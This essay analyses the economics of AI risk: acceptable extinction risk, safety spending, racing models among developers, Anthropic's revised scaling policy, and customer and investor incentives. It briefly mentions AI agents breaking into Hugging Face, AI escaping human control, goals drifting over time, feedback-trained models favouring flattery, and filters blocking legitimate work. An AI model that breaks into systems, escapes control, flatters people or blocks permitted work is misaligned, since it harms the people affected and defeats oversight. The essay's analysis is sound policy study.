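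The one-in-100,000 figure depends on how rich people already are. The formula behind it measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Working backwards from the results gives a starting multiple of about 47,000, which looks more like an income in dollars. At that level, people already have 99.998% of the maximum possible wellbeing, so AI can barely improve their lives. If they started at 50 times subsistence, the acceptable risk would rise to about 1%. That is a thousand times the published figure, but still well below the risk estimates some heads of AI companies give.

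Growiec and Prettner allow for disasters that come late. An AI system might start with the right goals and drift away from them, or its side effects might build up over decades. A company that has survived its first year with a powerful system may therefore still be in danger.

### How much safety work is worth paying for?

If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk would be worth $100,000 to each American. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. Spread over ten to twenty years, it is roughly 5–10% of income a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

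Real safety work would remove only part of the risk. In Jones's main case, spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and no amount of money could remove more than half. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it.

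These percentages look too high even using Jones's valuation of life. Ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost each American about $134,000 and reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones appears to count only one year's cost for ten years of spending. With the full cost included, his main case supports no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

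The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on that calculation, and it allows a simpler test. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an extra $1 billion of safety work is worthwhile for them if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the same work would have to lower its chance of losing everything by at least one in 1,500. Much useful safety work probably falls between those thresholds, where society would gain from it but no company would have a financial reason to pay for it.

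Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up far more. Even with γ at 1, people in their model would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less strange than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30% a year, the loss leaves people about seven years behind where they would have been. Many people would probably accept a seven-year delay to avoid a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies.

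Actual spending is much lower, though the estimates are old. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, that about 400 people worldwide were working on alignment in 2022, and that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Spending has probably risen a great deal since 2020, but even if it had grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, it would be less than 1% of what Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet expect to invest in 2026.

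Safety spending is also hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count the cost as safety or as product development. These estimates omit the cost of delays, although waiting a few weeks can cost a developer more than a year of safety research does. Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal". They are probably right that society would want to spend more, but how much more depends on what the next billion dollars would achieve, and nobody has measured that.

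### Managers would die too

A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people who run AI companies. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic's seven founders together owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. In the invented example, an early release would make each founder about 1.3% richer but, if the disaster were extinction, would also raise their chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points.

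This is a bad deal under the rule in Jones's growth model. The gain divided by the risk is 2.7, and the average American would want at least 6. Billionaires should want far more, since someone who consumes ten times as much as the average person would want 69 if γ is 2. An owner who expected to die in the disaster would therefore wait, even though the company would expect to profit from release.

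The owners' wish to survive protects other people only from disasters that would probably kill the owners too. If a disaster killed five million people, an American founder's chance of being among them would be about one in 70, even if all the victims were American.

The heads of AI companies may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner suspect this because people who dislike risk rarely build such companies. They add that competition may make leaders feel they have no choice but to take risks. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. The article cites Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive. He told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". One remark is weak evidence of anyone's preferences,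 but it suggests that fear of extinction need not stop a person from founding an AI company.

Fear of death can also make a manager want to develop AI faster. A 60-year-old who believes that AI will cure cancer and heart disease may see every year of delay as a threat to his own life.

### What if the risk is smaller, or the benefits larger?

The invented example sets the risk at 0.5%, but nobody knows the figure for any real model. The experts whom Growiec and Prettner list put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity anywhere from zero to almost 100%. Amodei has put it at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). These estimates cover all AI over many years, so a single release would add only a small part of the total.

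Companies have to make release decisions under uncertainty. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee it will get them right. A company that honestly believes the added risk is 0.05% would release the hypothetical model in good conscience, and society would approve if that estimate were right. An outsider who sees the release can't tell whether the company accepted too much risk or just made a low estimate. The people making the estimate also gain from a low one, which is a good reason to want a second opinion.

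In Jones's table, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, people should refuse any risk above 4.9% if AI only makes them richer, but accept up to 29% if it also doubles their lifespans. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% falls between these two limits, so someone who shares it could consistently build AI for its medical benefits but not for wealth alone. The comparison is rough because Jones's numbers are illustrative, but it helps explain how a person can sincerely fear AI and still want to develop it.

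Counting the lives saved by an earlier release can also reverse the answer in the invented example. Society would be better off releasing the model now if that brought another $190 billion of benefits, equivalent to saving 19,000 lives at $10 million each. A model that sped up the cure for a common disease by six months could plausibly save that many. Most patients would still get the cure if the release were delayed, but some would die before it arrived.

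A company can even be too cautious, because it doesn't receive the benefits to other people or bear the harm to them. If an early release were worth more than about $670 billion to society but still only $20 billion to the company, the company would reject some risks that society would accept. This might happen if a model could help stop an ongoing pandemic and the company gave the results away.

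## Does competition between developers make AI less safe?

Competition gives AI developers an added reason to hurry, though a developer with no rivals might still release a dangerous system. In most formal models of this contest, more competition brings more danger, but rivals hold back under certain conditions.

### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability, c, between 0 and m, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

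A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to real AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

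A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/m. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, because success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, and it happens with probability s. The team therefore gains d·s·e/m. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it d/n on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

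s·e/m = 1/n, so s = m/(n·e)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose 1, which is complete safety. With m at 1 and e at 0.5, teams choose 1 when two are competing, 0.5 when four are and 0.25 when eight are. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 50% and then to 75%.

Extra teams reduce the downside of cutting corners, since a team with a one-in-eight chance of winning has only a one-in-eight chance of being the team whose carelessness matters. They don't make cutting corners more useful, because d/m is the same however many rivals there are.

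All the teams are worse off as a result. With four teams, each can expect a payoff of about 0.31, half of what it would get if they all took full precautions. But if three did, the fourth would gain by cutting corners.

Money can enter the model through e. If winning is worth W to a company and a rival's success leaves it with L, then e is 1 − L/W. Suppose W is $2 trillion and L is $1 trillion, so e is 0.5. If the prize doubles to $4 trillion and the losers still get $1 trillion, e rises to 0.75, and four teams cut their safety from 0.5 to 0.33. If the losers' payoff doubled too, e would stay the same. More valuable AI therefore makes the race more dangerous only if the winner's payoff grows by a larger proportion than the losers'. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same payoffs to study a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous profit, which lowers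 e by making winning worth less.

### How much a lead helps

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead. The runner-up can overtake it only by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than that lead. The runner-up won't find the extra risk worthwhile as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than the lead divided by e. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

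More teams usually means a smaller lead. With m at 1, the average gap between the top two is 0.33 when there are two teams and 0.11 when there are eight. Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for teams that know their own capability but nobody else's. With m at 1 and e at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
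|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 8 | 75% | 80% | 78% |

In every row, AI is less safe when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that learns it has a close rival takes fewer precautions.

More teams can occasionally lower the risk. When m is 5, capability matters far more than corner-cutting. If each team also knows only its own capability, going from two teams to four reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.25%. This is because only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and the most capable of four teams is rarely weak.

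The model leaves out customers. In it, precautions always slow developers down and never win sales, so it describes work on reliability, which buyers pay for, less well than work on dangers they don't notice. Nobody has measured m or e for the real industry, so the percentages are only illustrations.

### Dividing the same money among more companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI.

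When more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger share of its budget on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a company that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it, though they might also believe they would build it more safely than anyone else.

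The same threshold determines whether investment makes the race more dangerous. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the money on safety, but once the number of companies passes the threshold, it makes AGI more dangerous. The same investment could therefore make AGI safer in an industry of two companies and more dangerous in an industry of twenty. Because the model is theoretical, it can't show which side of the threshold today's industry is on.

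The finding about extra competitors also assumes that total funding stays the same. A new company usually brings its own investors, so its entry changes the competitors' resources as well as their number. The effect on safety depends on the newcomer's goals too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could reduce the danger, partly because private companies would respond by slowing down.

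Merging projects has drawbacks that a model of speed and safety can leave out. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a forum essay, accepts that a merger would reduce racing among Western projects but raises the possibility that it would also end the "race to the top" on safety. A single project would not face pressure from competitors publishing better safety tests.

### Separating competition from damage to others

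A company that appears to be racing its competitors may be ignoring harm to outsiders, and might behave in much the same way if it had no competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effects of competition from those of ignoring harm to outsiders. In the paper's scenario, three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all follow the research limit that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and run a 4.1% risk.

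The joint limit counts only the developers' own interests. In this model, even three entirely selfish companies would each prefer to go almost four times slower if the other two did too.

Gan considers two changes, removing the contest for commercial leadership and making each developer take into account the danger it creates for its rivals. Removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap between those two risks if it is the first change, and less if it is the second. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

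These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing developers use half their computing power for research. Gan then sets the strength of competition to whatever level would make them do so. The result is therefore an estimate of how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, not evidence that it is that strong. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no level of competition in the model reproduces the assumed speed.

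Gan also tests a rule that makes every developer put a quarter of its computing into safety but doesn't otherwise limit its speed. The risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. In this model, slowing development reduces risk more than putting more computing into safety, because researchers keep learning while capability grows more slowly.

### When competitors hold back

Suppose two developers are each thinking of adding two months of testing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* identifies five conditions that make it more likely that both will do it:

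- High trust: each expects the other to keep its word.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both test.
- Low exposure: a developer that tests alone doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage: a developer that skips the tests while its rival does them doesn't gain much.
- Shared downside: both suffer if neither tests.

Frontier developers do badly on exposure because their customers can switch easily, although large cash reserves help. They also do badly on trust. In January 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

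Whether trust is enough depends on what kind of problem the companies face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to stop unless somebody enforces it. In 2025, the US research organisation RAND applied this model to the AGI race and concluded that incentives will favour acceleration until somebody designs ways to coordinate. But a company that fears disaster enough would rather stop whenever its rival stops. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the label and lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. This is a sensible approach because people with different estimates may be describing different games.

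*Racing to Ruin* describes two companies whose problem changes from competition to coordination when the risk is high. Both stop by a definite point if each can see immediately when the other stops, but they may race forever if they find out too slowly, because a company that stops first falls too far behind before its rival responds. Each also has to trust that the other is rational enough to stop, and with very little of that trust, they always race to disaster.

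*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause AI development and resume it later. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger appears when the leading company's AI gets ahead of that research. The paper studies two outcomes, racing and slowing down. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only slowing down is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, and two companies may race because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because companies give up less by waiting for it.

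Restraint is harder when companies can keep new capabilities secret until release, because a rival can then build a large lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams they model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, but it also has a reason to slow down if it can see that the rival has done so. A company that wanted to encourage restraint might therefore show others how much training it is doing without revealing how good its next model is, though in practice the amount of training is a strong clue to how good the model will be.

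Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies deciding whether to release a system now or test it privately first. If the rewards for being early are large and private tests are good, both may release too soon. If private tests are poor and the two systems have similar flaws, the companies may each wait for the other to go first and find out what goes wrong. The model assumes that companies can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage, so it applies better to faulty medical advice than to an AI system that has escaped human control.

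Whether competition makes AI less safe also depends on who suffers from carelessness. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless teams move faster but risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains, so a company has a selfish reason to be careful even in a race. This assumption fits a product recall much better than a catastrophe, which would also ruin the careful companies.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

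Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic justified dropping this promise in February 2026 as a response to a collective action problem, in which less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix and makes a pause depend on whether Anthropic has a significant lead.

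This is close to what the models predict. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can be more careful when its lead is larger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Such a pause can last only as long as the lead, so a company four months ahead would have about four months to solve whatever made it stop. If three companies are within weeks of each other, none has much of a lead and the promise may never apply. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

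Competition may not be the only reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training beyond a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Certainty is hard to reach in a young science, so a company might want a more flexible rule even if it had no competitors. But difficulty with measurement doesn't explain why a pause should depend on who is ahead. Competition is the simplest explanation for that part, and an Anthropic executive gave it when questioning whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

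Competition is also the most flattering explanation. A developer looks better saying that others would do worse than saying that a pause would cost it billions, and both reasons lead to the same policy. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argues that the old text was clearly unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one. This seems right, since Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, although it had much less revenue to lose.

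Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way when one developer holds back, so its restraint brings only part of the benefit of a common rule. Rivals' response to the original promise looks more like Gan's result. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

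Anthropic still delayed a training run by at least six weeks under the weaker promise. But a company can decide against a voluntary delay, so its competitors can't count on one when they make their own plans.

### Testing time, safety documents and release dates

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its next model, o3. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is typical, a one-week test would miss such capabilities.

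OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This could well be true, and a company that has tested several similar models should need less time for the next one. Shorter testing is worse only if testers miss problems they would otherwise have found. One way to check would be to give independent testers another two months with the same model and count the serious problems they found. Without such a check, the fall in testing time from months to days is good evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, but weaker evidence that its models were more dangerous.

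Developers have also released models without first publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling that version experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

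A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. xAI was a young company and may not have had enough staff to write one on time. Still, all three companies let customers use a model before outsiders could read about its risks. A developer with no rivals would have had less reason to do that, since it would have lost very little by waiting three weeks for the document.

The timing of releases is the clearest sign that developers watch each other. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Altman then declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, and the company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1.

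Some of this clustering could be a coincidence. Companies buy similar chips at similar times and may want new products ready before their customers set next year's budgets. Training a model also takes months, so Anthropic could not have built Opus 4.5 in response to Gemini 3. But a company can change a release date within a few weeks, and an earlier release leaves less time for final tests.

However, fast releases aren't always careless. Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro, yet it was the model with no catastrophic failures in *The Missing Red Line*, which gave models commercial goals. Hurrying may weaken checks for rare dangers more than it weakens behaviour that a developer trains into a model, and the experiment did not test for those dangers.

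### Would governments race anyway?

Countries can race without any hope of profit. In the 1940s the Soviet Union rushed to build the state-run Mayak plutonium plant to match the American atomic bomb. The plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from, and one of its waste tanks exploded in 1957. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the formula gives the same result whether the enmity between competitors, e, comes from money, fear or hatred.

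*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that market competition or an arms race could lead programmers to loosen restraints. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and abolishing the profit motive would not make all of them careful.

Commerce has brought far more money into the AI race than governments usually spend on a single technology. The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's prices. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet expect to invest about 20 times that in 2026 alone. A government convinced that AI would decide the next war might eventually spend as much, but it would probably have started later, giving safety researchers more time.

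The profit motive also creates competitors within each country. All four companies that released models in those two weeks of November 2025 were American. Rivalry with China might give the United States a reason to hurry, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would want to respond to Google within a month. A rule binding every American developer could remove much of this domestic pressure even if China ignored it, although American companies would then worry more about falling behind Chinese ones.

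A government project would not necessarily be safer than a company. It could stop without losing investors, but a secret military programme has no customers to complain about faults, and people it injures may struggle to sue. Two governments might agree on a limit more easily than six companies, because there are fewer parties and each can enforce the limit at home. Each government would still need to check that the other was complying, which would be hard because a data centre training a military model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

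## When do customers and investors reward safety?

Unlike a secret military programme, a private developer has customers who can take their money elsewhere, and part of what they pay for is safety. A bank wants reliability and privacy, as any business does, but it also needs a model that refuses to help fraudsters. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires such models too. He is surely right about what the bank wants, but it is less clear that a model good enough for a bank is safe for everybody else.

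### How a safety method became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and later helped make chatbots worth paying for. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 because they wanted a way to teach goals that nobody can write down exactly. For instance, there is no formula for a good backflip, but people can tell which of two attempts is better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements.

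To apply the method to a language model, a developer first pays people to write good answers, which the model learns to imitate. People then rank several of the model's own answers to the same request. A separate "reward model" learns to predict these rankings, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger and therefore much more expensive to run. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The training carried a small safety tax. It lowered scores on some standard tests, but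 the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

Training AI on human feedback makes it easier to sell because the training improves what people notice. People who rank answers judge them much as customers do. They can pick a clear answer over a muddled one, but they may miss a subtle flaw in a long program, and they may prefer flattery.

### How much safety will a business buy?

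Tsoy's October 2026 model gives a way to work this out. In it, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell.

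Each sale costs an agency:

a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b/n^β is the avoidable cost of errors. The parameter b sets how much errors cost the agency, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that cost. If β is 0.5, the avoidable cost is b divided by the square root of n, so the agency has to quadruple its data to halve it.

Suppose b is $100, each safety example costs $1 to collect, and an agency with 10,000 examples takes 100,000 bookings.

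| Safety examples | Avoidable cost per booking | Cost of the extra examples | Saving on 100,000 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.00 | – | – |
| 40,000 | $0.50 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 160,000 | $0.25 | $120,000 | $25,000 |

The agency would gain by increasing to 40,000 examples but lose money by going from there to 160,000. An agency with a million bookings would save ten times as much at each step, so it would gain from both. Companies with bigger markets therefore have a financial reason to spend more on safety.

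Competition pushes agencies to use even more safety data. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer errors has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the industry as a whole doesn't gain when customers switch. When five firms sell very similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and β is 0.5, the formulas imply that each firm uses 2.4 times as much safety data as would maximise their combined profit. For two firms whose services are less alike (0.5), it is 1.2 times as much.

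In the five-firm case, this is about 12% more safety than would maximise profits and consumers' benefits combined. But that total leaves out the harm that errors do to consumers, so this is not necessarily too much safety for the public.

The developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. In the basic version of the model, accidents cost it nothing directly, and it invests only because clients will pay more for safer AI. It pays for all of its safety training but shares the gains when it bargains over fees. Its general-purpose data also helps less than data about travel bookings would. Suppose 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of an agency's own, and the developer captures half of the gains through a flat subscription. It would then collect a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If it charged by use, as Anthropic mostly does, it would collect about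 an eighth in the five-firm market, because usage charges raise the clients' cost per sale and leave less profit to bargain over.

The clients could solve this by paying the developer to do more safety work, but each negotiates separately. As long as the clients also train the model themselves, they make up the shortfall at greater expense, so the chatbots end up just as safe.

If a danger doesn't threaten the clients, nobody would make up the shortfall. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. Even for these errors, b counts only the client's losses. If clients bore 3% of the damage from an error, the same formula implies that they would choose about a tenth of the safety data they would want if they bore all of it. For a catastrophe, nobody knows β, or whether collecting more examples would help at all.

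### What business buyers say and do

Businesses say they care about safety, at least in the sense of reliability. In a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 55% cited reliability as a concern and 53% privacy and security, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an analyst firm's machine-written article and survey respondents can name a concern without paying to fix it.

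Their spending is better evidence, but it is hard to tell what they are paying for. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Some may have chosen Claude because they trust it, and others because it writes good code. Many may not have compared safety records. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. An engineer who does this has probably seen how well Claude works, but little of how it responds to requests from terrorists.

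A company that wanted to compare developers' safety records would have a lot of work to do. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) had to combine three public databases and remove the duplicates to assemble 1,901 AI incidents, then identify who had provided the AI system and who had deployed it in each case.

Customers can easily see when a safeguard gets in their way. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic, meanwhile, was advertising that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions in its new models, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

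A safety filter can interrupt users less often without protecting less. Suppose a filter stops 100 biology questions, 99 from students and one from somebody trying to make a weapon. A better filter might stop only 15 of them, including the dangerous one, while a worse filter might stop 15 and miss it. The students would be equally pleased with either, so their business gives the developer a reason to reduce false alarms but not to make sure that the filter still catches dangerous questions.

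Customers sometimes want one kind of safety at the expense of another. When Mowshowitz discusses the weak third quarter of Anthropic's Fable model, he includes among its problems data retention, which is how long a company keeps what its customers type. A law firm may want the developer to delete everything immediately, but a developer that suspects a user of planning an attack needs the old conversations to investigate.

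### How Anthropic presents safety to investors

Anthropic markets itself as a safety-first company, but it has to persuade shareholders that safety is good for business. In its prospectus, it argues that AI has to become more powerful to become safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. On that view, growth supports safety because sales of Claude pay for the more powerful models that safety requires.

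This belief has some merit, since researchers can't study the faults of a model that nobody has built. It is also convenient for a company that makes money from powerful models. The same prospectus says that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

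Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices to avoid it. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. A prospectus has to attract investors, so its tone suggests what Anthropic thinks they want to hear. They apparently want to hear that safety brings in customers, but perhaps not that it might one day greatly reduce revenue.

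The filing also warns that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Customers can hardly take a capability into account when choosing a model if its developer hasn't discovered it yet.

Investors did not seem to mind some caution. Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong even though the prospectus disclosed the delay in training its next model. But we can't tell from this how they would respond to a year-long delay.

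### Share prices after the September warnings

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called on developers to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. When US markets reopened on Monday, the S&P 500 index of large companies fell only 0.48% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026), but one fund that tracks chipmakers lost 5.3% (Asianet Newsable, *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*). That morning, Alphabet and Meta were each up around 2%, and Adobe, whose software AI might replace, was up 3.6% (Reuters, *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers*, 2026).

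Investors seem to have reacted to slower spending rather than to a greater chance of disaster. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria says that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they already had. Nvidia would lose orders. If investors had suddenly begun to fear a catastrophe, shares in Alphabet and Adobe should have fallen too.

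Even this interpretation is uncertain. Investors learned over the weekend that AI might be more dangerous than they had thought and that developers might slow down to make it safer, and the effects of this news could have partly cancelled out. Oil prices were also climbing, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

Two days before Amodei's essay, Peck's *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reported that Naveen Sarma of S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that the danger could even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) says that investors had worried first that AI wouldn't work, then that it would work well enough to destroy software companies, and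 by September mainly that AI shares were overpriced.

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that investors would demand a substantial discount if the developers' safety claims were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic's shares may have sold at a discount when the company listed, since nobody knows what they would have fetched without the warnings, but any discount was too small to spoil the sale.

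### Do investors punish accidents?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly listed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the nearest comparison is with cyberattacks on other companies. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) finds that listed companies lost about 0.89% of their value on average after a cyber incident, but the loss was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected their calculation. Data breaches and attacks on health companies were among the exceptions that did more damage.

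A 0.89% fall in Anthropic's value would still have cost its shareholders about $14 billion in early December, more than the roughly $8 billion in computing payments due during a six-week delay. If investors reacted like that to every serious accident, a large company would have a good financial reason to prevent such accidents.

Investors tend to worry about the accidents that hurt paying customers. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, gave Peck the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after sending customers a faulty software update. Its shares later more than doubled in six months, partly because AI made companies more afraid of hackers, according to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. So investors may not punish a company for long, and a company that sells protection can profit when AI becomes more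 dangerous.

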